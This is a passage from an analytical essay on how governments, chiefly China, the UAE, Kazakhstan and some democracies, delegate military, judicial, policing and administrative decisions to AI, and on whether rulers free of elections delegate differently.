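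Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work. Taken literally, the understanding would rule out Phalanx's automatic mode, unless switching the mode on counts as involvement. If it does, the understanding would permit nearly everything either army is likely to want.

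Such a promise is easiest to keep for nuclear weapons because neither leader wants to give up the decision to use them. Each side is also safer if the other's computers can't start a war by mistake. But no inspector can confirm from outside that a missile force has no automatic mode, so the agreement will last only as long as both leaders think their weapons would survive an attack.

### Whether rivalry makes armies alike

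Autocracies and democracies face largely the same pressure to automate individual weapons. A sea-skimming missile gives a dictator's navy no more time to react than a democracy's, and jamming cuts off Ukrainian and Russian pilots alike from their drones. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have fielded weapons with some autonomy since the 1980s, far too many to belong to one kind of regime. An insulated ruler can ignore this pressure only if he has no capable enemy within reach, and freedom from elections doesn't protect him from it.

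But the pressure works slowly and unevenly. Horowitz notes that even in the middle of the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones because they trusted what they knew. He expects armies to trust AI too much at first and then, after some accidents, too little. Differences between two armies at any moment may therefore depend more on when each had its accidents than on who governs each country.

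Regimes are more likely to differ in how they automate headquarters, the levels of command between the weapon and the ruler. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told 80,000 Hours that armies have squads, companies and battalions largely because one commander can't direct 10,000 people at once. AI that can coordinate thousands of drones removes part of the need for those layers. Cutting them gives elected leaders and dictators alike a faster army, but it also leaves a dictator with fewer colonels who might join a coup. He should therefore be willing to accept a worse machine than an elected leader would.

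There is no good evidence yet that dictators are handing military decisions to AI. Both the American and the Chinese armed forces are buying software that advises commanders, and both say that commanders make the decisions. How each staffs its headquarters may be better evidence than its statements, because a ruler who wants only advice from AI still needs experienced officers who can tell when the advice is bad, while one who means to delegate can leave those posts empty or give them to loyalists.

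## China: wide use of algorithms under Party control

China's leaders face no competitive elections, but they face a powerful rival in the United States, which restricts their access to advanced chips. China is the best test of what a ruling party delegates to AI when it has foreign rivals but no voters to answer to, though it can't show what a ruler without such rivals would do. Its civilian government is better evidence than its army because more of the civilian work is public.

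### The AI Plus plan

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told every province and ministry to spread AI through the economy and the government. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. It calls for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

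Meeting these targets would not require much delegation. The plan does not define the penetration rate, and its examples of smart devices include AI phones, home appliances and connected cars. A city could pass 90 per cent because its residents had bought new phones, even if its officials still made decisions as before.

Officials most often give growth as their reason. The plan is meant to speed up "new quality productive forces", according to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). The phrase is the leadership's term for growth based on advanced technology.

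Control comes up mainly in the section on governance, which calls for AI in public-security warnings, law enforcement and "command and decision-making". The State Council wants ministries to "accelerate" the use of AI in managing the internet and in public tenders, where officials often take bribes, but to proceed in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way in ordinary government business.

The plan does not mention the United States, but foreign competition evidently influenced it. It calls for breakthroughs in Chinese AI chips, and a 2017 plan described AI as a new focus of international competition. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 plan, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, traces China's approach to science's role in rescuing the country from foreign aggression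 and internal collapse, and to an authoritarian state's need to control a fast-changing society. He thinks American pressure now reinforces both.

Growth, rivalry and control are hard to rank as motives for China's AI programme, partly because the leaders want growth to withstand the United States. Growth and rivalry explain the programme's size better than control does, since a government that wanted only control would not need AI in farming or elderly care. Control better explains which parts of the government are supposed to adopt AI fastest.

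The plan also puts pressure on lower-level officials. Although Xi Jinping does not need to win votes, mayors need promotions, and their superiors will look at whether their cities have met central targets. The State Council also promises more tolerance for failed experiments, which removes one reason for caution. A mayor may therefore automate an office that nobody in the central leadership particularly wanted to automate.

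### What judges do with AI in Shenzhen

Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bars AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may treat its output only as a reference, may refuse to use AI at all, and remain responsible for the result. Liu Guixiang, a judge of the court, repeated that humans must make the final decision (Yoo, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*, 2025). The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature much the same in March 2026 (Caixin, *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms*, 2026).

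Courts have nevertheless adopted AI widely. Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* cites an official 2023 report that more than 97 per cent of courts had software that automatically suggests similar cases, and 91 per cent had tools that recommend sentences. These figures don't show how often judges relied on the tools.

Shenzhen's courts have gone furthest in using AI. In June 2024 they introduced a system based on a large language model, which eleven judges had worked on full-time with a technology company. It summarizes the evidence, identifies what the parties disagree about, suggests questions for the hearing and drafts the reasons for the judgment. In Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), Zhuang Liu, a law professor in Hong Kong who spoke to about twenty judges and developers, said that the judge first reaches a provisional decision, the AI then writes a legal argument for it, and the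 judge edits the argument.

If judges do decide first, their use of AI is advisory. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, call this pattern typical and expect it to last. Liu told Yicai that it would not change for at least ten years, partly because AI couldn't yet judge the facts of a case. Models have improved quickly, so that reason may not hold for long. If it doesn't, the forecast depends on the rule that a judge must be responsible.

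Even under this arrangement, judges lose a useful check, because writing out the reasons for a decision can reveal that it is wrong. An AI that can argue well for any provisional decision may hide the decision's weakness from the judge. Liu calls this danger an echo of bias, but says there isn't yet enough evidence to show that it happens.

### Did AI make Shenzhen's judges 50 per cent faster?

Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 (50 per cent) more than in 2024, according to court figures Zheng reported in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. It is much less certain how much of that rise came from AI.

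The baseline may be too low. The court's figures imply 495 cases per judge in 2024, but the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) put the city's workload at more than 700,000 cases a year for 1,173 judges, or about 600 each. Either 2024 was an unusually slow year or the two sources count cases differently. From a baseline of 600, the increase is only about a quarter. Also, the AI system was already running for half of 2024.

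The system had assisted with just over 600,000 cases by the middle of 2026. The city's 1,173 judges would have handled about 870,000 cases in 2025 alone, so they probably dealt with most cases since the launch without AI. Suppose AI assisted with half the cases in 2025 and the other half took as long as before. To handle 50 per cent more cases in the same working hours, judges would have had to finish each assisted case in a third of the usual time.

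That seems unlikely for a system that mainly drafts reasons. Liu found that judges who handle small loan disputes had little interest in the system, because those cases need hardly any reasoning. Longer working hours or a larger share of simple cases could explain some of the rise. AI probably did save Shenzhen's judges time, but the 50 per cent figure doesn't show how much.

The figure still matters politically because other courts also have too many cases and too few judges. 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reported in September that the Supreme People's Court was testing the system's functions in 23 courts across 11 provinces and planned to extend them gradually nationwide.

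### Sentences recommended by AI in Shanghai

Shanghai's "206" AI system compares a case with past judgments, suggests whether to detain the suspect and predicts the sentence. Prosecutors see its output before they have reached their own conclusions. In *Access to technology, access to justice*, Wu and Lin (2025) studied how prosecutors and judges use the system. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), a summary of their work based on data from the city's prosecutors, they report that cases with AI assistance took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of sentencing recommendations made with AI and 65.6 per cent of those made without it.

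The comparison doesn't establish that AI caused either difference. The summary doesn't give the number of cases or explain why prosecutors used AI in only some of them. If they used it mainly for routine thefts, those cases would have been quicker and more predictable anyway. Both acceptance rates are also low by national standards. In recent years, China's prosecutors have reported that judges accept more than 90% of their recommendations. The Shanghai data may come from an earlier period or use a stricter definition of acceptance.

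More agreement between prosecutors and judges might not mean better recommendations. The 206 system gives sentencing suggestions to both, so a judge who accepts the prosecutor's figure may have received the same figure from the system.

Wu and Lin found in their fieldwork that prosecutors who see the AI's predicted sentence first find it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts justify doing so. Psychologists call this anchoring. It matters especially in cases where the defendant admits guilt in return for leniency, which make up 87 per cent of criminal cases in China. Prosecutors may show the defendant the AI's prediction while they negotiate, so the defendant may agree to a sentence close to it before a judge sees the case. Defence lawyers can't use the system or challenge its algorithm, and often don't know that the prosecutor consulted it.

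Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an initial opinion before they look at the AI's recommendation. Shenzhen's procedure already includes this step, but people outside the courtroom can't easily check whether judges follow it.

### When a final say becomes a rubber stamp

A judge's right to reject the AI's advice means less if rejecting it is burdensome. In July 2022, Chen's report *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* led many foreigners to believe that Chinese judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. The report drew on an article by Xu Jianfeng, who ran the information centre of the Supreme People's Court and had good reason to present the system as indispensable. A nationwide duty of this kind would contradict the court's December 2022 rule, which lets judges decline AI assistance altogether.

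Judges do face milder forms of pressure. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, describes a platform in Jiangsu province that compares each sentence with the one it predicted and issues a warning if the gap is too wide. Article 10 of the 2022 rules encourages courts to develop such warnings, along with tools to detect corruption among judges. A judge can ignore a warning, but a superior may ask about it later, and judges can avoid such questions by following the prediction.

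Heavy workloads make this worse. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year and handles 744 cases has about two hours and forty minutes for each. Spending half an hour justifying a departure from the AI's advice would take nearly a fifth of that time.

Courts could check whether judges' approval is a formality by reviewing cases where someone later found a mistake in the AI's input, such as a missing previous conviction. If judges rarely noticed the strange recommendations that resulted, the AI was making the decisions.

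Some of the discretion that judges lose goes to other people. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare Chinese courts with those in the United States, Britain and Australia. They argue that transparency about AI in the common law courts is meant to help the parties challenge a decision, while in China it makes a judge's work visible to supervisors. Whoever sets the threshold in Jiangsu influences how far every judge in the province can depart from the usual sentence without attracting attention. China's leaders have long struggled with local courts that protect local businesses and officials, so this oversight may be one of the system's main attractions for them.

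The leadership also needs someone to blame for a bad judgment. Chinese judges are responsible for life for the quality of their cases, and the Party can punish a judge but not a language model. Wu and Lin warn that AI undermines this accountability by letting a judge or prosecutor blame the algorithm or its developer. Public opinion is another reason to keep judges in charge. In a survey reported by Yicai, fewer than a fifth of Chinese internet users were willing to trust large language models in the justice system.

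In November 2026 the Supreme People's Court described two meetings about new draft rules on AI in trials. The participants agreed that judges must lead, that courts must not pursue efficiency at the expense of quality, and that nobody should rush ahead to attract attention or be first. They probably would not have needed to give this warning unless some courts were tempted to do so. One participant suggested consulting more front-line judges.

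### AI in city government and policing

City governments delegate most openly when decisions are small and the rules are clear. Hangzhou began using Alibaba's City Brain in 2016 to analyse traffic and adjust the lights. In 2018 Shenzhen began letting computers approve some applications without an official's involvement, including requests from new graduates to register as residents. The software approves an application if it matches government records. The decision is fully delegated, but it requires little judgment because it depends on simple facts, such as whether the applicant has the degree.

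Language models can take on less predictable work. In February 2025 Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their tasks include drafting and checking official documents and helping to sort residents' requests. The district's rules require each one to have a named human guardian responsible for supervising it.

A named guardian makes it easier to find someone to punish, but doesn't ensure that anyone checks the work. A guardian can easily supervise an assistant that drafts a few letters a day. If the assistant sorts thousands of complaints instead, the guardian can read only a sample, which may not include the complaints sent to the wrong office.

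Police use AI in similar ways. The Blavatnik School describes software in Kunshan that blocked a fraudulent transfer of 500,000 yuan within ten minutes, and a DeepSeek-based system in Yunnan that predicts where crime is likely so that commanders can send more patrols there. An error usually does limited harm, since a bank can release a blocked payment and a patrol can move on.

Police in Xinjiang have delegated much more serious decisions. Their surveillance platform flags people for things like using a VPN, having too many children or keeping an unusual amount of fuel. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the bulletin called "education and training", and put 706 in criminal detention.

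About two-thirds of the people flagged therefore lost their freedom almost at once. Officials still made some choices, since they did not detain everyone on the list. But they were choosing from a list generated by software, and the speed of the detentions suggests that many people had no serious individual review.

### Looking for corrupt officials

Anti-corruption work is an obvious use for AI in a state that distrusts its own officials. Investigators once relied heavily on tip-offs and spot checks, but software can compare bank transfers, land records and public contracts across a whole county. A Chinese article translated by Cowhig (2026) in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* gives several examples. Investigators in Xuyong county searched almost ten years of records, found 35 suspicious contract awards, opened cases against seven people and detained one. In Yuechi county,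 software flagged a nursing home that was spending 20 per cent more per resident than the local average, and its deputy director turned out to have invented care subsidies.

Lü Jingsheng is an enthusiast writing for a Maoist-leaning institute, so his account probably leaves out failures. But his figures for Jingmen, a city in Hubei, show how much work people still have to do. The city's 43 models flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries, which produced 85 leads, or roughly one for every 46 entries. Like any surveillance system subject to the calibration dilemma, the models flag far more cases than deserve action. Human investigators decide which leads to pursue and whom to punish.

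Officials can also resist a system because it works well. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported on Zero Trust, an anti-corruption system that researchers had tested in 30 counties and cities. It had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012, but several local governments had switched it off. Soviet ministries had blocked Glushkov's computer network for a similar reason, although China's central leaders have more to gain from exposing local officials than Brezhnev thought he would gain from the network.

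### Social credit without a single score

China's social credit system consists of many separate records and blacklists kept by courts, regulators and local governments, and much of it concerns companies. There is no national score for every citizen, although foreign accounts often describe the system as a single algorithm that assigns one.

The best-known blacklist contains people who fail to obey a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt they could afford. People at the court decide which debtors to list. Booking systems then automatically refuse to sell those debtors plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, which makes the punishment quick and difficult to escape.

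Some towns have tried scoring residents. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points, and officials added or deducted points for things like volunteering and traffic offences. Much of this was clerical work. Sesame Credit, which many foreigners mistake for the government's score, is a commercial product of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities to stop inventing blacklists and punishments with no legal basis.

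China has built something closer to an old-fashioned set of official files with fast electronic enforcement than to a single automated score. Such a score would delegate a great deal, because one model would affect decisions about travel, jobs and loans at once.

### Unrest, facial recognition and innovation

Purchasing records give the clearest evidence that control is one reason local governments buy AI. Beraja and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They matched these with government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that public-security agencies signed with companies making facial-recognition AI. They tracked each prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, over time and adjusted for changes in the economy, population and government revenue.

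About 18 extra incidents of unrest (one standard deviation) were followed by about 0.7 extra facial-recognition contracts (0.2 standard deviations) in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. When the researchers used only the variation in unrest that came from the weather, the effect was larger, at about 1.2 or 1.3 contracts. Purchases rose only slightly just before unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

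The purchases also changed the AI industry. Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-average recent unrest. Within two years these companies were producing about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and many of the new products were for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting, and other AI companies did not lose out.

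The motives behind AI Plus can therefore reinforce each other. A police chief who buys facial recognition out of fear of protests helps fund an industry that the State Council wants for growth and competition with the United States. Facial recognition gave Chinese leaders both greater security and a stronger industry, so the political replacement effect gave them little reason to block it.

The study's contract data end before language models became useful, so it is a limited guide to AI today. Beraja and colleagues also caution that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability. Police use facial recognition to identify people, but an officer can still decide whether to make an arrest.

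### What Chinese law says about automated decisions

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires anyone who uses personal data to make automated decisions to keep the process transparent and the results fair. It bans unreasonable price differences between customers and lets people refuse personalized marketing. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

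The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because the right of refusal may not apply if a clerk approves every recommendation without reading it. The article doesn't require the clerk to have the time, knowledge or authority to disagree.

The law also covers government bodies, but gives citizens less protection against them. An agency need not tell people that it is using their data if telling them would interfere with its official duties. If it breaks the law, its superiors or the data protection authorities can order it to make corrections. These authorities answer to the same Party leadership as the agency, so they are unlikely to stop a programme the leadership wants.

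Since 2021, the Administrative Penalties Law has also required agencies to review records from traffic cameras and similar devices before using them as evidence for fines. This gives drivers some protection against faulty cameras, though the review can become as routine as any other approval.

Enforcement is more convincing against companies. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines under which businesses may be liable if an algorithm harms customers by offering them different prices without good reason, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). *Reining in AI Power* (2026), an essay in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls algorithms "invisible decision-makers" and argues for clearer explanations when a decision has greater consequences. Its examples of high-risk uses are lending, recruitment and healthcare,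 and do not include detention.

### Decisions the Party keeps for people

The Party keeps human control over appointments more firmly than over almost anything else. Its organization departments investigate and recommend candidates, and committees of senior Party members choose. According to official accounts, Xi personally consulted 57 senior figures about promotions before the leadership changes of 2017. The Party's rules also warn against choosing officials simply by their votes or test scores. Software may help to collect a candidate's record, but a leader earns loyalty through the power to promote. If an algorithm chose officials on fixed criteria, they would have less reason to be grateful to the leader and more reason to please whoever set the criteria.

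Discipline lets the leader remove people and also spare them. Software that looks for suspicious payments may flag an ally as readily as an enemy. Human investigators can drop a lead or save it for later, and this discretion is useful to the Party partly because it can be used unfairly. If AI could open a case and impose a punishment by itself, the leadership would lose that discretion, unless someone secretly adjusted the system to protect certain people.

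On ideology, by contrast, the platforms' AI already decides which individual posts to remove, but Party officials decide what is forbidden. Developers must also test their models for compliance with the "socialist core values", and Sprick describes benchmarks that Chinese universities and laboratories have built for this.

The official line can change faster than a censorship model can be trained on it. In November 2022 loyal officials were still defending zero-covid, but within weeks they supported ending it. A model trained on the previous month's censorship decisions would have enforced the wrong policy. The Party can let algorithms remove millions of posts as long as its leaders set the line and can change it overnight.

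## Rulers without competitive elections who delegate early

The rulers of the United Arab Emirates can't be voted out, have far more money per citizen than China has, and aren't in a contest with the United States. Yet they have set a bolder goal for AI in government than China's leaders have. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

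The Emirates are a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. The seven rulers choose a president from among themselves, in practice the ruler of Abu Dhabi, and the ruler of Dubai serves as prime minister. Political parties are illegal. The rulers appoint half of the forty members of the Federal National Council, which can comment on laws but can't block them. If not having to face voters makes rulers slower to delegate to AI, the Emirates should be slow to delegate.

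### From draft laws to AI agents

The programme began with legislation in April 2025, when the Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, so that AI could regularly suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. PYMNTS reported that Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, saw an ambition to turn AI into "some sort of co-legislator".

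Nine months later the system was still under development. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said in Davos that authority "must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The government presented a white paper there under which AI would draft laws for people to review and then track each law's effects (Pinsent Masons, *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*). Al Hammadi added that the Emirates had changed 90 per cent of their laws in four years (Arab News, *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate*). They did that before the new system was ready, so slow lawmaking can't have been a pressing problem.

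In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*). In September 2026 the Cabinet approved what looks like a fuller version, with 32 AI advisors that assess the financial, social and other effects of each proposal and recommend what to do, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. That month Abu Dhabi's Executive Council also used an agentic AI platform in a meeting for the first time. The tools shaped the discussion and the crown prince approved the projects, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

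The agents that the federal government has launched do more modest work. The first four, from May 2026, help with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The customer-service agent finds information for the employees who answer the public, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. Fifty federal bodies then had 90 days each to launch a service of their own. But Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* describes the last phase of the 90 days as writing requirements and initial plans, so some bodies may have finished with a document rather than a working agent.

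| System | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Law drafting, still in development in January 2026 | Officials review the drafts; the Cabinet and the rulers pass the laws | The same people, by passing another law |
| 32 Cabinet advisors, approved September 2026 | Ministers, after reading the recommendations | The Cabinet |
| AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions, approved September 2026 | Not public | Presumably the Cabinet |
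| Tax-audit agent, launched May 2026 | Apparently the auditors it assists | The tax authority, a disputes committee or a court |
| Procurement, customer-service and technical agents, launched May 2026 | Mostly the staff they assist | The ministry concerned |
| Move of half of government to AI agents, due by April 2028 | The president ordered it | The president |

The system for issuing Cabinet decisions is the hardest to classify. It is supposed to work "within a governed framework" and keep decisions quick. It might only write up what ministers have agreed, or it might settle routine items that they never discuss.

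Ministers already can't study everything that reaches them. At the September meeting they approved the negotiation or signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda. If the meeting had lasted three hours and covered nothing else, each would have had about two and a half minutes, so officials must have settled most of them beforehand. If AI advisors take over that preparation and ministers still approve nearly everything, the Cabinet will have delegated those decisions without any visible change in its meetings.

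### Kazakhstan's AI director and Saudi Arabia's data authority

Kazakhstan formally went further. In September 2025 its government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds the state's stakes in oil, uranium, railways and other industries. Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* calls SKAI an independent member "with voting rights". It was to attend its first meeting only in test mode, according to Khodjayev (2025), in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*.

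SKAI's vote has had little chance to change a decision. The board decides by simple majority, and SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. No more than six human directors took part in any of those meetings, because a seventh, elected in December, missed all of his. When all six voted, SKAI could decide a question only if they split three against three. Such splits are probably rare, because the prime minister chairs the board and, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, the government is the sole shareholder and chooses the directors.

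There is no public evidence that SKAI's vote has ever changed a decision. Kazakhstan's company law has reserved board seats for natural persons, so the vote's legal force is in doubt. The fund describes SKAI mainly as an analyst that reads regulations and the board's decisions since 2008 (Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*). Its analysis could matter more than its vote, because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 in absentia, with directors voting from papers, and a director voting alone may rely heavily on a good summary.

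Saudi Arabia has put most of its AI effort into infrastructure. A royal decree created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) in 2019, and in 2025 the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, a company that builds data centres and Arabic language models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. SDAIA's best-known government work is advisory. In 2020 it reported that its analysis of official data had found more than 40 billion riyals (over $10 billion) in possible savings and extra revenue, and ministries could decide whether to act on the findings.

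The clearest Saudi case of delegation may involve little AI. In 2022 the justice ministry opened a virtual enforcement court for people who are owed money, and said the court cut the process from twelve steps to two and needed no human intervention. Its rules, like those for Shenzhen's automatic approvals, are simple enough for ordinary software to apply.

### Which motives would survive without rival states

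These governments had several possible reasons to delegate early, and the insulation argument depends on which of them count as pressure. A reason counts as pressure if a ruler who refuses to delegate would lose money, security or eventually power. It is only an opportunity if it makes delegation cheaper or more attractive but a ruler who ignores it keeps what he has. Some pressures and some opportunities exist only because of competition with other states.

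The need to replace oil income explains the Emirates' programme poorly, although it is a real pressure that would exist even without rivals, since the world may burn less oil. Abu Dhabi has state funds of about $1.7 trillion to draw on. In 2025 the Emirates pumped roughly three barrels of oil a day for each citizen and Saudi Arabia about half a barrel, so the end of oil should worry the Saudis more, yet they have been less ambitious about handing government work to AI. A country can also sell computing power without letting AI run its ministries. The best link between selling AI and governing with it is that a government can be the first large customer for local AI companies, as the Chinese police were for makers of facial recognition.

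Competition for foreign investment and talent is a stronger pressure, especially on Dubai, which has little oil left. Since 2024 Saudi Arabia has refused most government contracts to foreign companies whose regional headquarters are elsewhere, many of them in Dubai. The first federal services due to move to AI agents include those for businesses and investors, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Most of the population are foreigners who can't vote, but slow permits could lead them to leave. This pressure depends on their having other places to go.

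The Emirates' AI minister, Omar Al Olama, warned more generally that governments that fall behind risk a widening capability gap, though he was speaking to officials he wanted to move faster. War with Iran, just across the Gulf, had begun weeks before the April announcement, but the government cited faster and cheaper services as the reason for its plan and did not mention defence.

A small citizen population gives a ruler an opportunity to delegate to AI, even without rivals. The Emirates have only about a million citizens and already rely on foreigners for much of their work, so software that replaces a foreign clerk takes no job from an Emirati. Replacing an Emirati may save less money, because Gulf governments share their oil income with citizens partly through public jobs. The federal government plans to train 80,000 employees in AI. If half its work took half as many hours, it would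 need 20,000 fewer full-time staff, but it might have to keep paying many of them. This explanation also doesn't work for Saudi Arabia, which has about 19 million citizens, or for Kazakhstan, which has few foreign officials to replace.

Prestige depends on other states as an audience, but it is still an opportunity rather than a pressure, because a ruler who comes second won't be overthrown for it. Sheikh Mohammed promised "the first government in the world" to use AI agents so widely. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) likewise presented SKAI as a first. Democracies want firsts too, and Albania had given an AI system the title of minister a few weeks earlier. Prestige explains the titles and the timing of announcements much better than it explains a tax-audit agent that few people outside the tax authority will notice.

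Finally, few people in the Emirates can object. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute regards the country's centralised government as an advantage for a project like AI lawmaking, according to Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws*. This opportunity, too, doesn't depend on having a rival. But a lack of independent courts and opposition parties isn't enough to prevent obstruction, because the Soviet Union had neither and its finance minister still helped to stop Glushkov's computer network. The Emirati president has discouraged such obstruction. Ministers lead the AI teams in their own ministries, the government will judge them by how fast they adopt the technology, and the president's brother, Sheikh Mansour, oversees the programme.

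That explains how the Emirates can move quickly but not why their rulers want to. Turkmenistan's ruling family also relies on gas exports and faces no serious elections, courts or parties, yet it heavily restricts its people's internet access and has no known AI programme comparable to the Emirates'.

### How much of it is publicity

A sceptic could question how the targets are measured. The government has 1,633 digital services, so if it counts services, it could reach 50 per cent by converting about 817 of them, starting with the least used. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the goals of the strategy that the Cabinet approved in November, which include improving the quality and accuracy of government work by 90 per cent. Work that is already 95 per cent accurate can't become 90 per cent more accurate. The government may mean 90 per cent fewer errors, but to measure that it would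 first need a count of current errors.

The ruling families also keep the decisions that matter most to them and delegate lower-level ones. The five men listed as present in the official account of the April Cabinet meeting all belong to the ruling families of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. None of the announced systems chooses an heir, decides whether to go to war or orders a critic's arrest.

The sceptic is probably right about most of what exists today, but publicity can still lead to real delegation. Once the president has publicly promised a result by April 2028, a minister whose career depends on it has good reason to remove a human check that slows an agent down. A ruling family can also make every major decision itself while software makes thousands of small ones about permits and tax. Both cases involve the human decision chains that, according to the insulation argument, such rulers can keep.

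### Secure rulers who choose to delegate

The United Arab Emirates is evidence against the idea that insulation by itself slows delegation. Its rulers set the target although nothing at home forced them to, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts for a ruler secure enough to adopt a technology simply for the gain. So far the evidence is more in their intentions than in their results, since the agents in use mostly assist staff and nobody has published how often officials overrule them.

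The programme may also threaten these rulers less than it would others. They can deport a foreign engineer whom they distrust. According to Nandkeolyar's *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*, the Abu Dhabi company Presight helped write the white paper on lawmaking. Presight belongs to a group chaired by another of the president's brothers. The rulers have less control over the chips, because the most advanced ones come from American companies, which need Washington's permission to export them.

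Three enthusiastic governments can't show what insulated rulers usually do, and reluctant ones are easy to overlook, as Turkmenistan shows. Dubai is also only partly insulated because it has to compete for business in open markets, so its case is better evidence about the effects of not facing voters than of not facing competition.

None of this disproves the claim that such rulers could refuse. If the Emirati president cancelled the programme tomorrow, some investors would be disappointed and some ministers relieved, but he would almost certainly remain in office. He will have that choice only while the ministries can work without the agents. The promise to retrain 80,000 employees may therefore be more useful to him than it first appears, provided they still practise the work the agents have taken over.

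## How elections, courts and oversight laws affect delegation in democracies

A government that uses AI to handle benefit claims may later need the claimants' votes. The insulation argument assumes that elections still push governments to delegate, because a party that keeps slow human officials will lose to one that offers faster and cheaper services. That would happen only if voters noticed the improvement before the next election and cared about it more than about the AI's mistakes.

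### Voters like savings and distrust automation

Elected governments want the savings. In January 2025 the British government estimated that fully digitizing public services could be worth £45 billion a year, and two months later it told departments to cut their administrative budgets by 15 per cent by the end of the decade. In the United States, more than 300,000 people left the federal civil service in 2025. Forty-one federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI that year, up 69 per cent from 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Clearer reporting rules explain some of the rise, and nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a known status had not got beyond the pilot stage.

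Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a six-state trial in January 2026 in which contractors use AI to help decide whether to pay for certain treatments. A clinician must approve every refusal, but the contractors earn a share of the money saved.

Autocracies also have tight budgets and backlogs, so the pressure they create to delegate doesn't come from elections. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States. Brazil has one of the highest litigation rates in the world and manages its courts centrally, and its judges have adopted AI widely, even for core judicial work. American courts are decentralized and worry about due process, and they have been much more cautious. In this respect, democratic Brazil is closer to China than to the United States.

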